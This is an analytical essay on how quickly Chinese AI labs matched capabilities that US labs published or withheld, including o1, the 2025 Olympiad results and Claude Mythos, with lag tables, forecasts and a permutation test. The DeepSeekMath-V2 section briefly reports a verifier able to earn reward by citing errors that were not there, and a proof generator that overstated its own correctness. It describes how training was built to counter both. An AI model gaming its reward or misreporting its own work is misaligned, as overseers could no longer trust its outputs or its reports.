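DeepSeek's team wrote that V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have picked up some of those models' abilities indirectly. The team denied deliberately adding OpenAI-generated text during the "cooldown", the last part of this initial training. It said it made the reasoning examples for the later stages with DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3.

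Outsiders can't fully check this account without the training data, but a smaller experiment makes it more plausible. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba maths model that was released in August 2024, before o1, and so could not have learned from o1's answers. Its score on the AIME 2024 exam rose to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. On the 2025 exam, it scored 18.1% and Alibaba's version scored 4.6%.

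The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning substantially without help from o1. It does not prove that R1 had no such help, and a score of 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%. But OpenAI never showed users o1's raw chains of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply have downloaded them. The published recipe also worked on a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, and it reached about the same level as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own attempt to follow o1.

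## Gold-medal mathematics and Claude Mythos: models kept from the public

OpenAI hid how it made o1 but sold access to the model, so rivals could study its answers. Rivals had no access to the models that OpenAI and Google DeepMind used to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. DeepSeek matched the Olympiad score 131 days later. Rivals also had no access at first to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. A July 2026 forecast estimated that Chinese labs would match Mythos between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027, about nine to 14 months after its announcement.

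### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed

The IMO is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. It sets six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must write full proofs. A program can check an AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999, but an IMO proof is pages long and takes experts hours to grade. *MathArena* (2025) reports that publicly available models scored below 40% on the 2025 problems.

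On 19 July 2025, OpenAI's Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points out of 42. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) collects the company's statements. The model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, and three former IMO medallists graded its proofs. Wei credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in using more compute when the model answers. His colleague Noam Brown added that OpenAI had new techniques for tasks whose results are hard to check, and that the model could think for hours. OpenAI posted the proofs but didn't explain the techniques. It didn't plan to release a model this good at maths for several months.

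Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, and the IMO's coordinators graded its proofs. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, gave a few more details about the method than OpenAI had. The model explored several solutions in parallel and combined them. Google had trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques on data that included theorem proving. Google had also given it a collection of good solutions and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions.

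Both models were grade 5 on the disclosure scale when they were announced, because the labs gave outsiders results and a few hints but no access. But by 17 September, Google was offering paying subscribers a lightweight version of Deep Think, according to *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025). Rivals could therefore query a weaker version of Google's model for at least the last ten weeks before DeepSeek's release.

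### ByteDance's parallel attempt

ByteDance took part in the same Olympiad by official invitation. Its system, which Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Seed-Prover*, wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. This avoids the grading problem. In training, the model received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 if it didn't, much as DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for correct answers.

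For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover first proposed about 5,000 conjectures that might be useful. It tried to prove or disprove each one and kept those it proved as lemmas (intermediate results). After days of this it had several thousand lemmas, and it used a few hundred of the best to write the main proof. ByteDance needed people to translate the problems into Lean beforehand. A separate geometry program solved the geometry problem in two seconds.

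Seed-Prover and the geometry program solved four problems by the organisers' deadline of 18 July, and Seed-Prover finished a fifth afterwards. Four full solutions are worth 28 points, the silver-medal score Google DeepMind reached in 2024, when its systems also worked in Lean and took two to three days. ByteDance was therefore about a year behind Google in formal proofs, but only one problem behind the American labs at the 2025 deadline. It had clearly begun work long before those labs announced their results, so it was developing its system in parallel, and its timing is weak evidence of how fast a lab can follow.

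### How DeepSeekMath-V2 checks its own proofs

DeepSeek worked in ordinary mathematical language, as OpenAI and Google had. It had trained R1 with rewards for correct final answers, but these don't suit proofs, because a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning and many proofs have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek instead trained a model to grade proofs, then used it to train a model to write them.

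The grader, called the verifier, gives a rigorous proof 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof 0. DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from a maths-contest website, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. It then rewarded the verifier for agreeing with them:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

If the experts gave a proof 0 and the verifier gave it 0.5, the verifier earned a reward of 0.5.

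The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting errors that weren't there. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The model that writes the proofs, called the generator, also had to grade its own work. At first, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. DeepSeek discouraged this with a reward in two parts:

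reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment

The proof score comes from the verifier. The self-assessment part is high when the generator's score for its own proof agrees with the verifier's and the meta-verifier approves of the reasons it gives. With sound reasons, the extreme cases work out as follows:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
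| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't solve a problem receives a higher reward if its output acknowledges the failure than if it claims success. It receives the highest reward if it finds and fixes its errors before it finishes.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. DeepSeek had the verifier examine each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check any errors it reported. If enough confirmed analyses gave the same low score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine error, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely.

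DeepSeek also used a lot of compute at test time. For each of the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to rewrite the best proofs, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 35 of 42 points (83.3%), the same score OpenAI and Google had reported. It also scored 73.8% on China's 2024 national olympiad and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human scored 90. On a set of 60 proof problems that Google DeepMind had published, it beat the gold-medal version of Deep Think on the easier half and was competitive on the harder half.

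This is a claimed match, and the conditions were easier than Google's. Experts engaged by DeepSeek graded the proofs, the IMO problems had been public for four months, and DeepSeek limited the search by rounds rather than hours. But outsiders could test the result, because DeepSeek released the 685-billion-parameter model on 27 November 2025 under the permissive Apache 2 licence (Willison, 2025, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*). Since the paper also describes the training method, the match is grade 1.

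### The Olympiad lags

| System | Announced in 2025 | Result on IMO 2025 | Who or what checked it | Days after OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model, US | 19 July | 35 of 42 points | Three former medallists | 0 |
| Gemini Deep Think, US | 21 July | 35 of 42 points | IMO coordinators | 2 |
| Seed-Prover, China | Late July | 4 problems by the deadline, 5 in the end | Lean | Under 14 |
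| DeepSeekMath-V2, China | 27 November | 83.3% (5 problems) | DeepSeek's experts | 131 |

DeepSeek had taken 130 days to follow o1, so it took almost exactly as long to follow a model that nobody outside OpenAI could query. If o1's outputs had been the main reason for R1's speed, we would expect DeepSeek to have been slower the second time. Two lags are too few to settle this, especially as DeepSeek had a head start on proofs, having described its own formal prover in April 2025.

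Public models could also do more than their low scores suggested. Shao and colleagues cite a July 2025 paper by Huang and Yang, who claimed in its title that Gemini 2.5 Pro was capable of winning gold at that year's IMO. Huang and Yang had the model refine its own solutions, so DeepSeek could have learned from a public model that self-checking was promising. Shao and colleagues also gave some credit to Google's announcement, calling its result an "existence proof" that language models could verify complex proofs.

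A lab trying to catch up didn't need to find the method OpenAI or Google used, because several methods work. *Aristotle* (2025) describes another Olympiad-level system, which builds a Lean proof one step at a time with a tree search, while Seed-Prover writes a whole proof and then repairs it.

By the following summer, the capability had become cheap. Cline, which makes coding software, tested eight models, including Kimi K3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, on the 2026 Olympiad problems and reported the result in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*. But two AI models graded the proofs, so this is weaker evidence than marks from IMO coordinators.

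### What Anthropic withheld about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, mainly because the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Selected organisations could use it for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Google and Microsoft are also listed, so two American competitors had limited access that Chinese labs lacked.

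The system card is long, but its training section mentions little more than a mix of public, private and synthetic data, followed by substantial further training. Elsewhere, it refers unusually directly to a withheld advance. Using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Anthropic found that its models had improved 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos as before, depending on where it split the data.

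Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved to find out whether AI assistance had caused this acceleration, and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research. It told outside reviewers more about the advance but withheld the details from the public, calling them "research-sensitive". Aschenbrenner wanted American labs to protect this kind of secret, so Mythos is a better test of his view than a model whose only secret is its size.

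Mythos was grade 5 for Chinese labs for nine weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one new model. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) notes that the company had said less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were sufficient. By June it was more confident in its guardrails, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026).

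Fable 5 is grade 4. *Behold Mythos!* lists its parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Rivals could now try distillation, but Anthropic had made it harder. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5's safeguards cover distillation and that Anthropic passes some requests about building frontier models to an older Opus model. Access may also have been interrupted, since Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described the Trump administration as still debating, after the launch, how best to release the two models.

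### The projected lag after Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 100 days after Mythos Preview and 37 days after Fable 5. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list.

scaling01 then estimated how far Kimi K3 was from Mythos on the ECI. Neither model had an official score. For Kimi K3, scaling01 first tried converting its score on Artificial Analysis's index, which gave 158.3. Once Epoch AI had published some early results, scaling01 combined them with Moonshot's and calculated 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. A weak result on the difficult problems of FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro, helps to explain why the second figure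 was lower.

The score for Mythos is an estimate, because Anthropic had published only a score on its own index. That index uses many private benchmarks, and Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with public ones. Outsiders still converted the score, using models that appear on both scales. scaling01 estimated 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. Fable 5 provides a check because it has an actual ECI score of 160. scaling01 thought it was probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. This is consistent with its price, which Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* reports is less than half that of Mythos Preview.

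To forecast a match, scaling01 fitted a straight line to the scores of the best Chinese models over time and extended it until it reached 161. The same method also gave dates for Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai) separately:

| Trend extended to 161 | Central date | 90% interval | Months after 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 | 11 (8.7 to 14.4) |
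| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 8.6 (7.1 to 10.6) |
| Zhipu | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 | 8.8 (6.6 to 12.5) |

Kimi K3 was 5.5 points short, and Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 4.8 months, until 8 December. scaling01's forecast for Moonshot is two weeks later because Kimi K3 was about half a point above Moonshot's fitted line.

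The intervals are too narrow because they were calculated as if Mythos's score were exactly 161. At Moonshot's rate of progress, each point of difference in that score moves the projected date by almost four weeks. If Mythos scores 158, the match comes about two and a half months sooner, and if it scores 166, more than four months later. A straight-line projection also doesn't account for a new technique or a much larger model. I would put more weight on the trend for all Chinese models than on the trends for the two faster labs, since scaling01 chose those labs partly because they had been improving quickly.

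### Has a Chinese model matched Mythos?

No Chinese model had matched Mythos on the ECI when Kimi K3 came out, though the evidence from narrower tests was mixed. scaling01 reported that Kimi K3 beat every other model, including Fable 5, on WebDev Arena, where models build web pages. It matched Fable 5 at writing fast GPU code. These results suggest Moonshot had caught up with Anthropic's public model on some coding tasks, but they didn't include Mythos Preview.

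Security is the more relevant field because Anthropic restricted Mythos for security reasons. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 led the open models on a version of the ECI for cyber skills, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mythos was just over six months old at the time of the report, but GLM-5.3 had come out before the report, so it had probably matched a model slightly older than Mythos.

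Later that month, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. But GLM-5.3 started from a published fix, whereas Mythos could find unknown flaws.

Mythos was unmatched on the ECI in July and probably unmatched in cyber skills in mid-October. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came out after the October cyber comparison, so it is uncertain whether either has matched Mythos.

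At least one American company seems to have been faster than Chinese labs in security. Within weeks of Mythos 5's release, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, which Axios reported was ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. More chips or word of mouth could explain OpenAI's speed.

### How to count an unfinished lag

A lag that hasn't ended is still informative, because it must be longer than the time observed so far. Suppose followers matched one technique after four months and another after six, and a third is still unmatched after eight. Leaving out the third gives an average of five months. Counting it as eight months gives an average of six, which is also too low because the actual lag will be longer. The median is more robust, because it is six months however long the third lag turns out to be.

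The observed lag should run to the last test that showed a gap, not to today's date. By early December 2026, eight months had passed since Mythos Preview was announced, but that doesn't mean it had gone unmatched for all eight. On the ECI, it can safely be said only that the lag exceeds 100 days, the time between Mythos Preview and Kimi K3. In cyber skills, the lag probably exceeds six months. The 11-month figure is a forecast, so it shouldn't be averaged with completed lags.

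Leaving Mythos out would also bias the comparison. The models Chinese labs have not yet matched tend to be the newest, and makers disclose least about those. Counting only the models Chinese labs have matched would therefore make secrecy look less effective than it is.

### Months inside the lab

For Mythos, the choice of starting point changes the central forecast by more than three months:

| Clock starts | Months until 7 March 2027 |
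|---|---|
| First internal use of an early version, 24 February 2026 | 12 |
| Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 11 |
| Public release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 9 |

The first of these dates is uncertain, because the version that staff used in February may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced. The wait before an announcement also varies between models. Delaney and Acharya (2025) wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. But Brown called OpenAI's Olympiad result "brand new" and said it had surprised many of the company's own researchers, so OpenAI probably announced the result soon after its model became capable of it.

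The former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos told Axios that Chinese labs might well be keeping very good models private too. If Chinese and American labs wait equally long before releasing a model, the lag between their releases matches the true gap between them. scaling01 suspected that American labs wait longer, and guessed that their more thorough safety testing could add a month to the true gap. In July 2026, scaling01 also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because the legal position on releasing them was unclear, which would have made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

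The comparison may leave out some capabilities. Delaney and Acharya expected companies to keep some systems internal permanently, especially those that speed up AI research, because selling them would help competitors. If a lab never announces such a system, outsiders can't measure how long competitors take to match it, even if secrecy has delayed them by years.

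## The lags side by side

Chinese labs took longer to match the techniques that originators published than the ones they withheld, when both are timed in the same way. They claimed to match three published techniques after an average of 18 months, and four withheld ones after an average of about four months. Most of the published techniques are older, and Chinese labs were much slower to catch up in 2020 than in 2025, so the difference doesn't mean that secrecy helps followers.

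The table lists the techniques roughly from most to least disclosed. Lags are in months from the first showing, and a dash means there is no dated match.

| Case | Grade | First shown | First claimed match | Lag | First measured match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 2, later 1 | June 2020 | – | – | – | – |
| AlphaFold 2 | 3, later 1 | November 2020 | July 2022 | 19 | – | – |
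| GPT-3 | 2 | May 2020 | August 2022 | 26 | – | – |
| AlphaFold 3 | 5, later 2 | October 2023 | August 2024 | 10 | – | – |
| 100,000-token window | 3 | May 2023 | October 2023 | 5 | – | – |
| Million-token window | 3 | February 2024 | March 2024 | 1 | – | – |
| Sora | 3 | February 2024 | April 2024 | 2 | September 2024 to May 2025 | 7–15 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | March 2023 | October 2023 | 7 | May 2024 | 14 |
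| o1 | 4 | September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 | January to May 2025 | 4–8.5 |
| Sora 2 | 4 | September 2025 | – | – | December 2025 to January 2026 | 2.5–4 |
| Olympiad gold medal | 5 | July 2025 | November 2025 | 4 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5 | April 2026 | – | – | – | Over 3; forecast 11 |

Some of these lags are less certain than they appear. GPT-3's lag is 16 months if a match in Chinese alone counts. The lags for long context windows are based on advertised length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares a Chinese model with Gemini at a million tokens and claims that the Chinese model beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests, but this is the developer's own result and came two years after Gemini 1.5.

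### How the order depends on the definition

The more disclosed group consists of the mixture-of-experts layer, GPT-3 and the two AlphaFold models. The less disclosed group consists of both Sora models, GPT-4, o1 and the Olympiad result. Long context windows belong in neither group because outsiders published the methods that the original developers withheld. Mythos is left out of the comparison because it has no completed lag.

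| How the lag is timed | More disclosed | Average | Less disclosed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First showing to first use | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10.5 | 2, 2, 4 | 3 |
| First showing to claimed match | 10, 19, 26 | 18 | 2, 4, 4, 7 | 4 |
| First showing to measured match | None | – | 3, 8.5, 12, 14 | 9 |
| Publication to first use (more disclosed); first showing to measured match (less disclosed) | 2, 4, 5, 11 | 5.5 | 3, 8.5, 12, 14 | 9 |

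The measured lag for Sora is 12 months, ending when Alibaba's model passed it on VBench. For o1 it is 8.5 months, ending when an open model matched it on a broad set of tests.

Published techniques took longer to match in the two rows that have data for both groups and time them by the same standard. Withheld techniques took longer only in the last row, which uses the most lenient standard for published techniques and the strictest for withheld ones. It is easy to make that uneven comparison by accident, by taking one figure from a paper about AlphaFold and another from a leaderboard.

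Measured matches would be the best evidence, but they exist only for withheld techniques, because the general indices used to date them begin in 2023, after the labs had stopped publishing. This stricter standard therefore can't show whether secrecy made a difference, since there is no published technique to compare with.

### What seven cases can prove

Three published techniques and four withheld ones have a claimed match. A permutation test shows how easily chance alone could produce a difference between groups this small.

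Write the seven lags on seven cards, shuffle them, and deal three into a pile marked "published". There are 35 possible piles:

(7 × 6 × 5) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 35

If the labels are unrelated to the lags, all 35 possible groupings are equally likely. The test counts how many of them show a difference at least as large as the observed one.

If secrecy had worked perfectly, all three published techniques would have had shorter lags than all four withheld ones. There are 35 ways to choose which three of the seven lags belong to the published techniques, and only one gives them the three shortest, so the one-sided probability would be 1/35, or 2.9%. Seven cases can't give a stronger result than that. If just one published technique had a longer lag than just one withheld technique, the probability would be 2/35, or 5.7%, which misses the 5% threshold that many researchers use. Ten cases split evenly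 could be divided in 252 ways, so the result could still meet the threshold with a few exceptions.

The published techniques took 26, 19 and 10 months to match, and the withheld ones took 7, 4, 4 and 2. Every published technique took longer than every withheld one, which is the opposite of what the claim that secrecy lengthens lags predicts. The seven lags can be divided into groups of three and four in 35 ways, and all 35 are at least as favourable to that claim as the actual division. The probability of a result at least this favourable arising by chance is therefore 35/35, so the cases give the claim no support. For the opposite claim, that followers match withheld techniques sooner, the probability is 1/35. If no direction was chosen beforehand, that probability doubles to 5.7%.

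This result is also fragile. Baidu matched AlphaFold 3 ten months after DeepMind's preview but only four months after the paper. If the lag is counted as four months, 4 of the 35 piles do as well as the real one, and the probability rises to 11%. The cases aren't fully independent, either, since DeepSeek matched both o1 and the Olympiad result.

Even a very low probability would rule out only luck, because the test can't distinguish an effect of disclosure from an effect of any other difference between the groups, such as their dates.

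### How the cases compare with overall measurements

Epoch AI found that since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The measured lags in the table run from 2.5 to 15 months, so these cases don't seem unusual. But Epoch's average can't replace the missing group of published techniques, because nearly all leading American models have been closed since 2023 and the average therefore also mostly reflects lags under secrecy.

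Other overall estimates range from two months to ten. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI averages the gap over every day, whereas most other analysts measure it on the day a follower releases a model. Suppose a Chinese lab releases a model every four months, and each is five months behind the leader when it comes out. The gap then grows from five months to nine before the next release, so the daily average is seven months, compared with five when measured on release days.

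The choice of tests matters more, as two recent Chinese models show. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's paper put the gap at three to six months on reasoning. CAISI calculated that the scores in that paper, taken at face value, would place the model only two months behind, a smaller gap than DeepSeek's own estimate.

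CAISI next tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in cyber skills with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two Claude models released in the previous two months. For comparison, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, took each model's score on Artificial Analysis's index and looked up when a closed model first reached it.

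| Source of the estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3–6 months (reasoning) | Under 2 months (coding) |
| Artificial Analysis's index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | 8 months | 6 months |

CAISI's method resembles the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but it uses individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Every 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the day before it, scored 1260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

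The individual scores show where that difference comes from:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

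All three models score near the maximum on the public mathematics and science questions and are hard to tell apart. DeepSeek V4 Pro falls well behind on the other three tests, none of which DeepSeek had reported. PortBench is private, and CAISI used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outsiders may have seen. This fits the wider pattern, in which open models trail by eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones.

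CAISI's eight-month figure is probably the better guide to general ability. A government agency could choose tests that make a foreign rival look weak, but CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. A two-month figure may still be right for someone who mainly needs the skills that public benchmarks cover.

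The measured lag also depends on how "level" is defined. Epoch AI reported that the best open models trailed closed ones by three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025, less than half its figure for Chinese models over nearly the same period. The open group includes Meta's models, but Epoch AI also used a looser rule for counting open models as a match than it did for Chinese ones.

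Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses task length instead of exam-style scores to compare models. Its data, from the research group METR, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

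All these estimates may be too short because, as Epoch AI notes, leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models.

### New evidence on the Mythos lag

Government tests confirm that Chinese labs were well behind Mythos in cyber skills in July 2026. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Kimi K3, released 100 days after Mythos was announced, scored 32%, according to CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

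The gap may have closed on more general tests. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave Kimi K3 a higher combined score than Fable 5 on agent tasks, though they still preferred Fable 5 for their own work. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro at 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, which implies that it had overtaken Fable 5 on the index he used. Both results concern Fable 5 rather than Mythos Preview, so neither ends the lag in the table.

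### Are followers getting faster?

Cloutier and colleagues argued in August 2026 that the time open models took to catch up had roughly halved twice. They divided the recent history of language models into three eras and chose different benchmarks for each. Within each era, they scaled the results on each test so that the best was 100, then averaged the tests with equal weight. They then measured how long open models took to match the era's first closed model.

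| Era | First closed model | First open model to match it | Time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek's R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 |

The article's text doesn't give the length of the lag in the early scaling era. The table's figure of 17 months, counted from GPT-3.5 Turbo's launch in March 2023, is consistent with the claim that the lag halved.

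A trend through three points depends heavily on each of them. Cloutier and colleagues started the agent era with Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable, but they reported that GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to match GPT-5.2. Using that pair for the agent era, the time to match falls from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third.

The study also measures open models, and the one that caught up in the early scaling era was American, so only the other two figures are Chinese lags. Part of the improvement came from a better starting position. The best open model began the early scaling era 35.8 points behind and the reasoning era 12.1 points behind, although these gaps come from different tests and aren't strictly comparable.

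Cloutier and colleagues also considered the objection that American labs now spend longer on safety testing, which would make followers look faster than they are. They replied that long waits between training and release are not new. GPT-4 came out 218 days after it finished training, while Fable 5 came out about 114 days after Mythos finished training, assuming Mythos finished in mid-February.

Epoch AI's figures don't show the same acceleration. Its average lag for open models rose slightly, from three months in 2023–2025 to four in the first five months of 2026. Both findings can be correct, because Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day and every leading model, while Cloutier and colleagues timed one match per era. Open models may now match the first model of a new kind sooner without getting any closer to the newest leading model.

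Extending such trends has already produced one wrong forecast. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, by Dborin, the founder of the company Doubleword, used a chart of the gap between open and closed models to predict when the gap would close. On the predicted date, Raschka still measured a gap of three months.

The evidence that Chinese labs have become faster at matching techniques is stronger over a longer period. They took 19 and 26 months to claim matches with the two techniques from 2020, and no more than ten months for any later technique they have claimed to match.

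### Why a raw comparison misleads

American labs disclosed less over the same years that Chinese labs became faster at matching their techniques. Published techniques therefore tend to be earlier than withheld ones, and the Chinese labs' increasing speed can hide the effect of secrecy or make it appear reversed.

In this invented example, secrecy always adds four months to the lag:

| Year | Recipe | Lag if published | Added by secrecy | Observed lag |
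|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Published | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2022 | Published | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 2024 | Withheld | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 2026 | Withheld | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The observed lags average 17 months for the published techniques and nine for the withheld ones. Secrecy delays followers by four months, but these averages alone would suggest that it speeds them up by eight. If followers had improved by two months at each step instead of six, the observed lags would be 20 and 18 months in each group. Both groups would average 19 months, and secrecy would seem to have no effect.

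Comparing techniques from the same period avoids this problem. A single withheld technique from 2022 that took 18 months to match would show the effect of withholding, because the published one from that year took 14. But if every early technique is published and every late one withheld, separating the effect of withholding from that of followers' improvement requires an assumption about how fast they were improving.

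The real cases come close to that situation. When the seven techniques are ordered by when they were first shown, the three published ones with a claimed match rank first, second and fourth. Only two of the 35 possible groups of three are that early or earlier. Whether a technique was published is therefore almost as closely associated with when it was first shown as with how long it took to match.

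A rough calculation shows how much the date alone could explain. The SemiAnalysis figures fall from 8.5 months for o1-preview to 4.8 for Opus 4.5, which came out 14 months later. At that rate, lags halve about every 17 months. Starting from GPT-3's 26 months in 2020, the trend predicts the following lags for the withheld techniques, with no allowance for secrecy:

| Technique | Predicted lag | Claimed lag |
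|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 7 |
| Sora | 4 | 2 |
| o1 | 3 | 4 |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2 | 4 |

Both columns average about four months, so the trend could account for the whole 14-month difference between the published and withheld groups. The calculation is too crude to show that secrecy had no effect, because it takes a trend from two recent lags and extends it back over four years. A slightly steeper trend would predict shorter lags, so secrecy could have added a month or two, while a gentler one would make the withheld techniques look easier to match.

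AlphaFold 3 is the only published technique from the later period, so it allows the only direct comparison that avoids most of this problem. Baidu matched it ten months after the preview, which is longer than the lag for any of the four withheld techniques. That was four months after the paper, about the same as the lags for o1 and the Olympiad result.

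## What besides disclosure could explain the differences

The date of a technique could account for the whole difference between the published and withheld groups, because the conditions that affect how fast Chinese labs can follow changed between 2020 and 2026. The labs bought more chips, gained experience, began training on the answers of American models, and learned about new methods from sources other than the originator's papers. Some of these changes make secrecy look less effective than it is, and others make it look more effective.

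### How much performance comes from compute

Chinese labs' shortage of chips may have lengthened some of the lags. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much compute matters. They gathered scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then looked for the values that best fitted this equation:

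ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which stretches scores between 0 and 1 over an unlimited range so that a straight line can fit them. The period term measures progress that the whole field shared. The company term measures how much better a developer's models score than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. The remainder is whatever is specific to one model. A model that scores 30% has log-odds of −0.85. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79, which raises the predicted score to 49%.

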